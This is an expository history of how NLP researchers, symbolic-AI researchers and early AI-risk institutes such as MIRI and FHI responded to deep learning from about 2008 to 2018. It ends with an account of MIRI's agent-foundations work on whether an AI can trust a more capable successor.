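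The main reason was the variety of their tasks. *What's Hot in Human Language Technology* (Chai, Sarkar and Mihalcea) lists eighteen topic areas at the 2015 meeting of NAACL, one of the field's large conferences. Researchers in different areas mostly used different datasets and scores, so a better translation system gave someone working on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or hostile) little reason to switch. The tasks also differed in form. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the usual ways of modelling them into seven kinds, including giving a whole text one label, labelling every word, and turning one sequence of words into another.

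R-CNN had shown that features learned from ImageNet could be used for more than one vision task. Language researchers had no labelled dataset that could serve most of their tasks in the same way.

For decades NLP researchers had mostly used fairly simple learning methods, such as support vector machines, on features designed by hand. Often each word in the vocabulary had its own feature, and nearly all the features were zero for any given sentence. Such a system treats "excellent" and "superb" as unrelated, so if it is trained on reviews that include "excellent" but not "superb", it learns nothing about "superb".

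### Collobert and Weston's network

In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston published a network that dealt with this problem. It gave each word an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. The first layer looked up the embedding of each word, later layers combined the embeddings of neighbouring words, and the output was a label. Networks for different tasks shared one table of embeddings, so anything learned about a word in one task was available in the others.

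In *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, Young, Hazarika and colleagues (2017) credit Collobert and Weston with first showing the value of training embeddings in advance. They also report that in 2011 Collobert, Weston and colleagues beat most of the best existing systems on several tasks, including tagging parts of speech, finding names, and working out who did what to whom in a sentence.

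That work came a year before AlexNet and covered tasks the field cared about, but it had little practical effect at first. According to *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*, researchers widely adopted the main ideas of the 2008 paper only years later. The paper won a test-of-time award in 2018 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Some people who were in the field at the time partly blame its benchmarks for the slow turn to neural networks. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 NLP researchers, held between November 2022 and May 2023. One recalled that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had once paid for risky ideas but began to demand yearly scores under a director appointed in 2001. Some complained that ideas lost their funding if they did not score well immediately,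 and the study links this to the decline of neural networks "until 2011". Others disagreed sharply and said that benchmarks had helped the field by bringing people together to compare methods. Benchmarks had made vision researchers take AlexNet seriously, so they evidently discouraged work on neural networks only while the scores were poor.

Networks also took a lot of work to build. Interviewees remembered writing their software from scratch or using their own group's code, and one said that re-implementing other people's papers took "like 90%" of the time. This became easier once shared toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch supported language work, but TensorFlow only appeared in 2015. Researchers who wanted to build on the 2011 results would therefore have had to do a lot of engineering.

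### Word vectors

Word vectors were much easier to adopt. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a fast way to learn embeddings from unlabelled text. One version predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other predicts the neighbours from the word. Young and colleagues explain the first with a single neighbour, c. The probability that the missing word is w is

p(w | c) = exp(u_w · v_c) / Σ exp(u_i · v_c)

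Here v_c is the vector of the neighbour, u_w is the vector of the candidate word, and the sum runs over every word i in the vocabulary. The product u_w · v_c multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions.

Suppose the neighbour is "drink" and the vocabulary contains only "tea", "coffee" and "granite", with products of 2, 2 and −1. The exponentials are about 7.4, 7.4 and 0.4, so the model assigns probabilities of 49 percent each to "tea" and "coffee" and 2 percent to "granite". Training adjusts the vectors to make the words that actually occur more probable. Because "tea" and "coffee" appear near similar words, their vectors become similar, and a system that has learned something about one can apply it to the other.

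The vectors became popular partly because, unexpectedly, adding them could combine the meanings of words. Adding the vectors for "man" and "royal", for example, gave something close to the vector for "king". One obvious fault was that "good" and "bad", which appear in similar sentences, could end up with almost the same vector, a problem for sentiment analysis. Another was that a word with two meanings, such as "bank", had only one vector.

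A researcher could add ready-made word vectors to an existing system, such as a support vector machine, without changing the rest of it or training a deep network. This makes the field's turn to deep learning harder to date, because word2vec has only one hidden layer and isn't deep learning in the sense used here. GloVe, a popular alternative from 2014, counts how often words occur together and then compresses the table of counts.

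Word vectors spread quickly. *ACL 2018 Highlights* reports that they dominated the conferences of 2015 and 2016. Some people suggested that the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) change "Empirical" in its name to "Embedding".

### Neural translation

Translation researchers were the first large group to replace a whole system with a neural network. Most translation systems then were statistical, and pieced a translation together from phrases matched in large collections of translated text. In September 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, and two Google colleagues presented a single network that handled the entire translation. An encoder converted the source sentence into a vector, and a decoder generated the translation word by word, using the vector and the words already generated. The researchers trained both parts together on sentences paired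 with their translations. A method called attention, published at about the same time, let the decoder use particular words of the source instead of relying on one vector for the entire sentence.

Neural machine translation went from promising to dominant in about two years. At WMT, a yearly translation contest, a neural system from Montreal was competitive with the best statistical systems in 2015. In 2016, neural systems from Edinburgh came first or joint first in most of the language directions they entered. Google began moving its public translation service to a neural system later that year.

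The 2016 contest was arguably the deciding result for translation researchers. It was weaker evidence for researchers working on other tasks, because a network that translates well does not obviously help to find the names in a news story. Translation also had an unusual advantage, because governments and international bodies had already translated millions of sentences for their own purposes. Many other tasks needed people to write labels specially.

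### Manning's address and Jordan's doubts

In July 2015 Christopher Manning of Stanford, then president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), spoke about deep learning in his presidential address. He published part of the address that December as *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (Manning, 2015). He wrote that waves of deep learning had been reaching the field for several years, but that 2015 seemed to be the year when "the full force of the tsunami" hit its main conferences.

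Some people outside NLP predicted worse. At a deep learning workshop in Lille that summer, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared NLP to "a rabbit in the headlights of the Deep Learning machine". Manning told his colleagues not to panic. He was pleased that leading machine learning researchers had named language as the problem to work on, and argued that the problems of language would remain whichever learning method proved best.

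Much of his argument was a response to Michael Jordan of Berkeley, a prominent machine learning researcher who had answered questions on Reddit in September 2014. Jordan said he would spend a billion dollars on a NASA-sized research programme for NLP, but he doubted that deep learning would solve it. He found the results for language much weaker than those for vision, and he was less convinced that the right approach to language was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures".

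Manning agreed about the results, writing that higher-level language processing had not seen the sudden error reductions of 25 or 50 percent that deep learning had brought to speech and object recognition. He thought language might never see such gains, because they might be possible only where a program starts from a raw signal. Unlike a pixel, which means very little by itself, a word is already a compact symbol, so a network may have less to learn.

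He also thought that most of the progress so far had come from word vectors, and said that using them was not the same as building deep learning models. He urged researchers not to settle for gaining "a couple of percent" by adding word vectors. He expected deep models to prove useful too, and wrote that neural translation was beginning to show their power. He was much less convinced by Jordan's second doubt than by the first.

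This caution was a fair description of the results so far. When Jordan spoke, neural networks had produced no result in language comparable to those on Switchboard or ImageNet, and the first strong translation networks were only just appearing. Manning also had no obvious reason to play down neural methods. He had co-created GloVe, so he might have been expected to exaggerate what word vectors had achieved.

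The caution was less justified as a forecast. By 2014, speech and vision researchers had already seen deep learning, which they had distrusted, outperform their own methods. Manning said only that the gains could easily stay modest. Jordan's second doubt was a stronger claim about how to approach language, and it has held up poorly, since the systems that later transformed the field were large networks trained on huge amounts of text. Nobody in 2014 had shown that such a system could handle many language tasks at once, so it was reasonable to want evidence, but there was little reason to expect that it couldn't.

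In the address, the president said that deep learning had swept through the main conferences, but still thought that its largest gains might be confined to speech and images. The date when a field recognized deep learning can therefore reveal little about what the field expected from it.

### When most researchers switched

The most direct attempt at a count is a chart by Young and colleagues, which shows the percentage of long papers at ACL, EMNLP, EACL and NAACL that used deep learning over six years. They offer it as evidence of an increasing focus on deep learning, but don't explain in the caption or introduction how they decided which papers qualified. A paper that fed word vectors to a support vector machine might or might not have been counted, and there may have been many such papers in 2015 and 2016. The chart is therefore better evidence that deep learning's share grew than of the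 year in which it passed half of the papers.

Contest entries give some idea of what people were building. *Architectures of Meaning, A Systematic Corpus Analysis of NLP Systems* (2021) maps which components appeared together in systems entered in SemEval, a series of contests on the meaning of text. The map for 2015 is split between different designs, and the study treats that year as a transition towards neural methods. Deep learning components are at the centre of the map by 2017 and dominate by 2019. Mapping components avoids the problem of uninformative titles, but a component can be central to the map without appearing in most systems. People who enter contests may also switch sooner than researchers whose subjects have none.

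People at the conferences describe a similar sequence. Chai and her colleagues named word vectors and deep neural networks as the two trends in methods at NAACL in 2015. Their examples of deep networks covered six tasks, including translation, choosing between the senses of a word, and describing videos. They chose examples rather than counting papers, so their slides show only the range of tasks the method had spread to by then.

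The mood had changed by the summer of 2017, when Abigail See reported on the ACL conference. *Deep Learning Trends* (2017) reproduces the opening of her report. She wrote that deep learning had recently swept over the field "like a tidal wave", and noticed anxiety beneath the optimism. Researchers were asking whether any of the old NLP was left, and whether neural networks were now the only technique they needed. In her keynote, Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh voiced worries that included having no money for graphics processors and losing a familiar way of working, which she expressed as "I really like my features!"

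According to *ACL 2018 Highlights*, Manning called 2017 the year of the "BiLSTM with attention", a network that processes a sentence in both directions and learns which words to give the most weight. These networks were still very common at the 2018 conference. *A Survey of the Usages of Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) also describes a considerable and very recent upsurge in the use of deep learning in the field.

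July 2015 is the most reasonable recognition date, because the head of the field's main association told its members that month that deep learning had arrived. Mid-2017 is the best estimate of the majority date, though it could be a year too early or too late. The estimate is based on impressions and the SemEval maps, and it excludes papers that used only word vectors. Including those papers could make the majority date 2015 or 2016.

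The lag from AlexNet, in October 2012, was two years and nine months to recognition and a little under five years to a majority. From the translation network of September 2014, it was ten months and just under three years. From Collobert and Weston's 2008 paper, it was seven years and about nine, but starting there treats an idea few people had noticed as if it had already been decisive.

### BERT and the second surprise

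BERT, a Google system that appeared in October 2018, was the nearest thing to an AlexNet for the whole field, although most researchers were probably using neural networks by then. It was trained on ordinary text to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, which required no human labels. Researchers could then fine-tune it for a particular task on a small labelled dataset, much as the R-CNN team had done with images. BERT's vector for a word also depended on the sentence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money had different vectors.

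BERT was built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. A transformer uses attention to relate the words of a passage directly to one another, instead of processing them in order. BERT soon beat the best results of earlier neural networks on many tasks. Researchers who had built a separate model for each task could now start from BERT.

The citation counts of Gururaja and colleagues show how unusual this was. They took 77,235 indexed papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and measured what share of each year's papers cited each work their interviewees had named as influential. In 2021, 46.7 percent cited BERT. Only two others passed 20 percent in any year, the transformer paper with 27 percent in 2021 and GloVe with 21 percent in 2019. A citation doesn't prove that someone used the method, and citations for word vectors were split among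 several papers. But if one result had turned the field to deep learning between 2013 and 2017, it would probably have been cited more widely.

The study also searched the text of some papers for the names of techniques and software. These counts are noisy, since "Moses", for example, is both a translation toolkit and an author's name. The researchers used them mainly to check the interviews, in which people described a repeating cycle. After an important paper, many researchers apply its method to every available task, until the easy gains run out and more of them start studying its flaws. One interviewee who had worked in computer vision compared the papers that followed BERT with those that followed AlexNet. *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) analysed ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 2000 to 2022 and found that researchers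 were taking up important new methods faster than ever.

Yet even researchers who already used neural networks could misjudge the transformer. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history published in 2025. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembered his research team dismissing transformers in the summer of 2017 as "just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas thought the transformer was the wrong model for language, and still does, but he had not realised that it could "do amazing things" if trained on enough data. His student Nazneen Rajani read the transformer paper in his reading group and thought it looked like a turning point.

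Larger models shocked researchers even more. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations, and felt he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a "party trick" by asking it logic questions he expected it to fail, but he had to admit that it was much more than that.

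OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At EMNLP a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last NLP conference. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) found that the share of papers mentioning language models rose from 35 percent at ACL in 2020 to 84 percent at EMNLP in 2023. The share was already rising before ChatGPT, so the change was steadier than the recollections suggest, though a paper can easily mention a language model without using one.

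The people in the oral history were speaking with hindsight, and striking stories are more likely to be published. But several of them were admitting their own mistakes, which makes exaggeration a less likely explanation for the surprise they described. These researchers had accepted neural networks as a tool, and many used them every day, but they underestimated how much more the same kind of network could do with more data and computing power. Before the largest models arrived, Sam Bowman, then at New York University, noticed that more and more of the scores groups submitted to a benchmark came from old or simple ideas applied on a larger scale.

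## Symbolic AI, 2012 to 2018

Speech, vision and language researchers turned to deep learning after neural networks outperformed their methods on the tasks they studied. Symbolic AI researchers had less reason to switch, because most of them worked on planning, logical reasoning or knowledge representation, which AlexNet didn't do.

### Planning a delivery

In one example, a van and a parcel are at a depot. One road runs from the depot to a mill, and another from the mill to a school. The van has to take the parcel to the school and return to the depot.

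Knowledge representation means writing such a situation down in a form a program can use. A simple scheme has facts, such as "the van is at the depot", and actions with conditions and effects. Driving from the depot to the mill, for example, requires the van to be at the depot and leaves it at the mill. Logical reasoning, which MIRI's researchers also relied on, derives facts that nobody wrote down. If the parcel contains glass, glass is fragile, and fragile parcels may not travel on unpaved roads, a program can conclude that this parcel needs a paved road.

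A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Here the shortest plan has six actions: load the parcel, drive to the mill, drive to the school, unload the parcel, and drive back in two stages. Larger problems are much harder. With 20 places and ten parcels, the van can be in any place and each parcel can be in any place or in the van, which makes about 330 trillion possible situations.

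A planner therefore needs a way to estimate which situations are closer to the goal. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes a common method, which is to solve an easier version of the problem in which facts never stop being true. In the easier version of the delivery, the van still counts as being at the depot after it has driven away, so the plan can leave out the return journey and takes four actions instead of six. The planner can compute this underestimate quickly and use it as a guide. The same method works for any problem written in this form and requires no training.

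A network that recognised parcels in photographs could have supplied some of the planner's starting facts, but it could not have found the route. Planning was much like a task field, because its researchers held competitions that had produced hundreds of benchmark problems. A deep network that beat the best planners in those competitions might have been a deciding result. AlexNet had won a contest in image recognition, not planning. AlphaGo came closer, since choosing moves in a game is a kind of planning, but it kept the search and added networks to it.

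### What 16,625 abstracts show

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), published in MIT Technology Review, is the broadest count of methods in AI research. It tracked the words in every abstract in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, up to 18 November 2018.

The largest change Hao found was a move from knowledge-based systems, which rely on rules written by people, to machine learning. This move was under way by the early 2000s and had little to do with deep learning. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most. Hao says researchers moved because a useful knowledge-based system needed far too many rules, which made such projects slow and expensive.

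Neural networks competed with support vector machines and several other methods through the 1990s and 2000s, and pulled ahead only in the early 2010s. Reinforcement learning rose a few years later. Hao attributes that rise to AlphaGo's victory over the world champion in October 2015, but its opponent that month was Fan Hui, the European champion.

Symbolic AI had lost its leading place to machine learning in general about a decade before AlexNet. Symbolic AI researchers were already used to working on unfashionable methods when deep learning arrived, which may have made deep learning easier for them to ignore.

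The figures do not show when most AI research had turned to deep learning. The scale on Hao's chart of methods stops at 40 percent, so fewer than half of the abstracts seem to have mentioned neural networks even in 2018. Abstracts can omit methods that the papers use, though probably less often than titles do. Hao also warns that the collection starts only in 1993 and contains only a fraction of each year's research.

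The share of symbolic papers could also have fallen while their number rose, because the collection grew so quickly. Suppose an archive received 200 papers in 2010, half of them on logic or planning, and 3,000 in 2018, of which 300 were on those subjects. The symbolic share would have dropped from 50 percent to 10 percent, even though the number of symbolic papers tripled. Hao's percentages also don't distinguish researchers who changed their methods from newcomers who had always used neural networks.

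### Levesque and the crocodile

Some symbolic researchers explained why they were not switching to deep learning. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto, where AlexNet was built, won the 2013 research excellence award of IJCAI, a large general AI conference, for his work on knowledge representation and reasoning (IJCAI, 2013). In his award lecture, "On Our Best Behaviour", he argued that a program can imitate intelligent behaviour well with simple tricks, and that the science of AI should study what real understanding depends on.

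One of his example questions was whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person who has never considered this can work it out from the animal's short legs and the height of the fences. A program could also reach the right answer, "no", just because it had found no record of a crocodile doing so, but the same method would fail on other questions.

Levesque wanted tests that programs could not pass with tricks. In 2011 he had proposed the Winograd schema, a question about a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so counting which words often occur together should not help much. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promotes the challenge, IJCAI hosted a contest in 2016 with a $25,000 prize. The best entry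 answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, and nobody won.

Deep learning researchers answered Levesque mostly with results. By 2019, transformer models trained on large amounts of text and fine-tuned on similar questions were answering more than 90 percent of Winograd schemas correctly. Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others who had developed the challenge later published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, though they did not accept that the models had acquired common sense.

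Levesque's general point still holds, since a high score can have many causes. But he had picked this test because he thought a program would need knowledge and reasoning to pass it. He was wrong either about that or about what a program could learn from text, and either mistake makes his argument a weaker reason to have ignored deep learning.

### Functions and models

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, made a more detailed case in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). He wrote a first draft in November 2016 and held it back for some months after a colleague warned him that it sounded negative. *Communications of the ACM* published the article in 2018.

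Darwiche accepted that neural networks had surprised most AI researchers, including many in machine learning. But he thought their success showed more about the tasks than about the networks. Researchers had discovered that some abilities, such as recognising objects, could be reproduced fairly well by fitting a function to data, which means finding a formula that turns given inputs into the right outputs. They had long known that networks could do this in principle, but they now had more data, faster computers and better statistical techniques, and had found commercial uses for which the resulting functions were good enough.

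Darwiche also thought that people had quietly lowered their standards. Early translation researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfection, partly because an error in an intelligence report could cause a political crisis. But someone reading a foreign web page is satisfied with any translation that conveys the gist. He did not object to such uses but did not think they showed that machines understood language.

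Darwiche's strongest argument was that a function learned from data leaves out how things affect one another. Suppose someone blows air into a balloon, which lifts a lever resting on it. From enough measurements, a program can learn a function that predicts the lever's position from the amount of air. If someone pinches the balloon, that function is no help, but a model of the mechanism is. Darwiche borrowed a similar example from Judea Pearl, a pioneer of probabilistic and causal reasoning in AI. A list of turns will get a driver to a destination until a road is blocked, but a driver with a map can find another way. No list of practical length could cover every possible blockage.

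Some people who heard these ideas before publication said that Darwiche had undervalued new training methods such as dropout. He answered that these belonged among the better statistical techniques he had already credited. Another listener objected to his claim that neural networks had only matched abilities found in animals, because no animal can play Go. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo was not simply a neural network but a collection of AI techniques that researchers had been working on for at least fifty years. His reply left out that AlphaGo's networks could play about as well as the best earlier programs without any search, which no animal can do.

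Darwiche asked whether deep learning could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle-school student. In 2019, the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo system, which relied heavily on transformers, got more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right on an eighth-grade science exam. The exam excluded questions with diagrams, but it was close to the test Darwiche had named. His worry that nobody could explain a network's decisions has held up better. A patient who is told to have surgery still wants a reason, and a doctor can't read one from a network's weights.

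Darwiche also wrote that recent progress was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios", and blamed public fear of superintelligence on poor explanations of what had happened. But he added in a footnote that a colleague, Mike Wellman, had told him that if deep learning's success had surprised so many researchers, they should be prepared for other sudden advances.

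### Problems of any size

Hector Geffner, a planning researcher in Barcelona, compared learners with solvers in an invited talk at IJCAI in 2018. Learners, such as neural networks, work out a function from experience. Solvers, such as planners, compute the answer to a problem from its description.

Geffner's main technical objection was that a neural network's inputs have a fixed size. That works for chess and Go, where the board size never changes, but not for the delivery problem. A network built to take ten parcels as input cannot take an eleventh, whereas a planner accepts any number. Learners also needed experience of related problems, while a planner could start on an unfamiliar one immediately.

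He supported this with a comparison on Atari games. DeepMind's network needed a great deal of training but then played very fast. A planner called IW(1) needed no training. It explored possible moves in order and discarded any situation that contained no fact new to the search. In one version, the facts were the values of the game's 128 bytes of memory. Each byte can have 256 values, so there were 32,768 possible facts, and the search could never keep more situations than that. The planner performed about as well as the network, though one version needed half a second of computation before each move. It also needed a copy of the game to try moves in, an advantage that a robot or a delivery company would not normally have.

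One reply was that attention, the method used in neural translation, let networks handle inputs of any length. Geffner answered that a network using attention processes only part of the problem at a time, which creates a new difficulty, and that attention might be more useful for carrying out a plan than for finding one.

This view was reasonable in 2018 but has become much harder to defend. Transformers, which are built on attention, accept problems of very different sizes written out as text. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. GPT-5 did worse when they replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones, a change that doesn't affect conventional planners. Conventional planners also still need far less computation,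 and every plan they return is valid for the problem as written.

### Outside the training examples

The critic who attracted the most attention was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had also founded a machine learning company but was not a symbolic AI researcher by profession. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with deep learning, including how much data networks needed, their trouble with cause and effect, and how easily people could fool them.

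He thought many of these problems came from one weakness. Networks did well on cases similar to their training examples but often failed on cases outside that range. In 1997 he had trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them in binary, using only even numbers for training. A person would have understood the rule after a few examples. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen, but failed on odd ones, and gave 14 when shown 15. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so training had never required the networks to produce a 1 in the last place.

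Those networks were tiny, but Marcus pointed to similar failures in modern ones. A program that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 networks fell from 75 percent to 36 percent. These failures are stronger evidence than the 1997 experiment because people were citing such systems as successes at the time.

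Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and did not want researchers to abandon it. He argued for hybrid systems in which neural networks handle perception and symbolic methods handle abstraction and inference. He admitted that symbolic systems had often been brittle by themselves. He also feared that the field would settle on methods that were easy to improve and neglect riskier ones that might lead further.

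Deep learning researchers started arguing with Gary Marcus on Twitter about his critique within 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected that Marcus had played down achievements such as translation, where networks learned useful representations and outperformed anything symbolic AI had produced. This was a good reply to the suggestion that networks merely sort inputs into categories, but it did not address their failures outside the training range.

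Marcus's description of the networks of 2018 was more accurate than his forecasts. He suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and wrote that it had little to offer on commonsense questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Large language models now answer such questions easily, mostly because they trained on far more text, which is close to the opposite of what he recommended. But systems can still fail oddly on unfamiliar cases, and because they train on most of the public internet, it is hard to tell whether a model has gone beyond its examples or has only seen more of them.

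Marcus restated the case for hybrids in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), and they have had some clear successes. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combine neural networks with formal proof systems, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six working in ordinary language. Hybrids were evidently productive, but Marcus was wrong to think they were the only way forward.

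### Who switched, who combined and who stayed

Symbolic researchers could respond to deep learning by switching to it, combining it with older methods, or continuing to work on the same problems while other parts of AI grew. The evidence that many of them switched is weak. Hao's abstracts show that neural networks became more common, but that could have happened even if no planning researcher changed methods.

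Researchers were under pressure to switch to deep learning. Darwiche described AI as "bullied by success", meaning that the whole field tends to pursue whatever is working. Researchers need grants, publications and students, so each has a good reason to follow the fashion even if the field suffers. He had seen this before, when probability displaced logic in the late 1980s and logic nearly vanished from AI courses. A young vision researcher told him that a top conference would no longer accept a vision paper without a deep learning component, "which is kind of depressing". The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* makes a similar argument from economics, that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Such pressure probably affected students choosing a subject more than professors who already had one.

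Combinations are easier to document. Geffner regarded AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, as an effective combination of a learner and a solver. As in AlphaGo, a network guides the search, but AlphaZero's network then trains on the better moves that the search finds, which makes the next search stronger.

Planning researchers had begun similar work by 2018. *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (2021) cites two papers from ICAPS 2018, the main planning conference, on training deep networks to choose actions in planning problems. Siddharth Srivastava, who had been publishing on planning for years, and Pieter Abbeel, a leading deep reinforcement learning researcher, both worked on one of them. Also in 2018, Delfi, a system from IBM and the University of Basel, won the planning competition's track for lowest-cost plans. It converted each problem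 into an image and used a convolutional network to choose which conventional planner would try to find a plan.

These are individual cases, and a count of methods at ICAPS would be better evidence. But Geffner knew the field well, and he wrote that most work on planners and solvers aimed to extend what they could already do, as did most work in deep reinforcement learning. Neither group was mainly trying to combine the two approaches. His account and the 2018 papers suggest that most symbolic researchers kept their problems and methods, while a minority had begun to build hybrids.

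July 2017 is a reasonable recognition date because Darwiche said publicly that month that function fitting had outperformed the model-based approach on certain tasks, and that this had surprised mainstream AI researchers. This was four years and nine months after AlexNet, but only 16 months after the Lee Sedol match. The date depends heavily on one article, and Darwiche was describing a change in AI as a whole while arguing that work in his own part of the field should continue. The evidence does not support a majority date for symbolic AI by the end of 2018.

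## The institutes that studied AI risk before 2016

Two small institutes, MIRI in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, did much of the full-time research on the risks of advanced AI before 2016. Their staff studied the future of AI, which the symbolic researchers did not, but both groups mostly worked on questions that deep learning had not answered.

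### Staff and size

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The institute spent its first decade largely on spreading concern about AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it shifted from outreach to mathematical research between 2013 and 2015 and stopped holding large public events in the same period.

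Yudkowsky was almost MIRI's only full-time researcher in 2013, and the research team still had only about six people in May 2016. MIRI's budget for 2015 was $1.65 million, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Nate Soares, its director from 2015, later said that many of his colleagues had studied physics, and that those who programmed tended to be interested in formal logic, probability or the theory of programming languages.

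FHI was somewhat larger, with perhaps fifteen to twenty people by 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers came mainly from philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience. AI was only one of their subjects. Even after the institute had grown, FHI (2017) listed AI safety as one of four research areas, alongside AI strategy, biological risks and the long-term future.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, almost two years after AlexNet, but gives deep learning little attention. It mentions neural networks mostly in its opening history of AI, as one of several alternatives to hand-written rules. Most of the book is about what goals a superintelligent system might have and how people could control it, and those arguments apply to many kinds of AI.

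Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out. Go experts had also expected a similar wait.

### Yudkowsky's early view of neural networks

In a 2008 blog post, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky made fun of people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea. He wrote that promoters had been calling the networks revolutionary for thirty years and that the networks had still not produced real AI, but he drew no particular conclusion from this failure.

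His readers still disagree about whether this was a prediction. Some say he was only attacking the bad argument that neural networks must lead to intelligence because they resemble the brain. In another post that year, he criticised people who admired the networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood. On this reading, he did not rule out success with neural networks but thought it would be bad news, because he hoped for a clear theory of intelligence.

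That is a fair reading of the posts, but his colleague Rob Bensinger later confirmed that Yudkowsky had expected other methods to succeed first. There is also weaker evidence that his doubts continued after AlexNet. Someone who followed a Facebook discussion sometime between 2014 and 2017 remembers him saying that deep learning's success had shifted his opinion, but that he still did not see neural networks as the main route to general AI. Nobody seems to have found the discussion.

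In 2008, doubting neural networks was normal. The Toronto speech results came a year later, and one early enthusiast later recalled that the field's most confident promoters had little more to show than a win in a handwritten-digit contest. In his view, almost everyone except Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, misjudged how soon deep learning would succeed.

### Trusting a successor

In 2014, MIRI published its first technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They list problems they thought researchers should understand before anyone built such a system, such as how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor.

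Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if it can prove from a fixed set of logical rules that the action is safe. It must decide whether to hand the plant over to a smarter program that uses the same rules. The old program can't work out in advance what the new one would do in every situation, because if it could, the new program would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

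The old program therefore needs a general argument that any valve the new program opens is safe to open. The argument is that the new program will open a valve only if it has proved with T that opening it is safe, and anything it proves with T is true.

The second step causes the trouble. Let φ stand for a statement and □φ for "T proves φ". To trust its successor, the old program has to prove

□φ → φ

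for every statement φ about safety. It says that if T proves something, that thing is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A related result, Löb's theorem, is more damaging here. If T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T also proves φ itself.

Let φ be "opening every valve at once is safe". Suppose the old program could prove that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that opening every valve at once is safe. In the same way, a program that could justify complete trust in its own kind of reasoning could prove any statement, including that any other dangerous action is safe.

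One way around this is to give the old program an extra rule that T is reliable. It can then trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor lacks the extra rule, so it can only trust a program that reasons with something weaker than T. Each generation would have weaker logic than the one before, although the aim was to build better reasoners.

Real systems would probably reason with probabilities instead of strict proofs, so the difficulty might arise only in the logical setting. Soares and Fallenstein reply that many of the same obstacles appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. They also report partial solutions for simple models.

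Their reply makes the problem harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that a neural network would ever face it. The problem arises when an AI decides how to build its successor. AlphaGo trained against versions of itself, but the training algorithm made all the changes, so no version had to prove anything about the next. In 2014 nobody knew whether a system trained like AlphaGo would ever design its own successor, or whether its reasoning would look anything like logic if it did.

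### Why the method seemed not to matter

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to face. They thought solving these problems would help whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. Much of the other work would have to wait, because nobody could yet study a working design.

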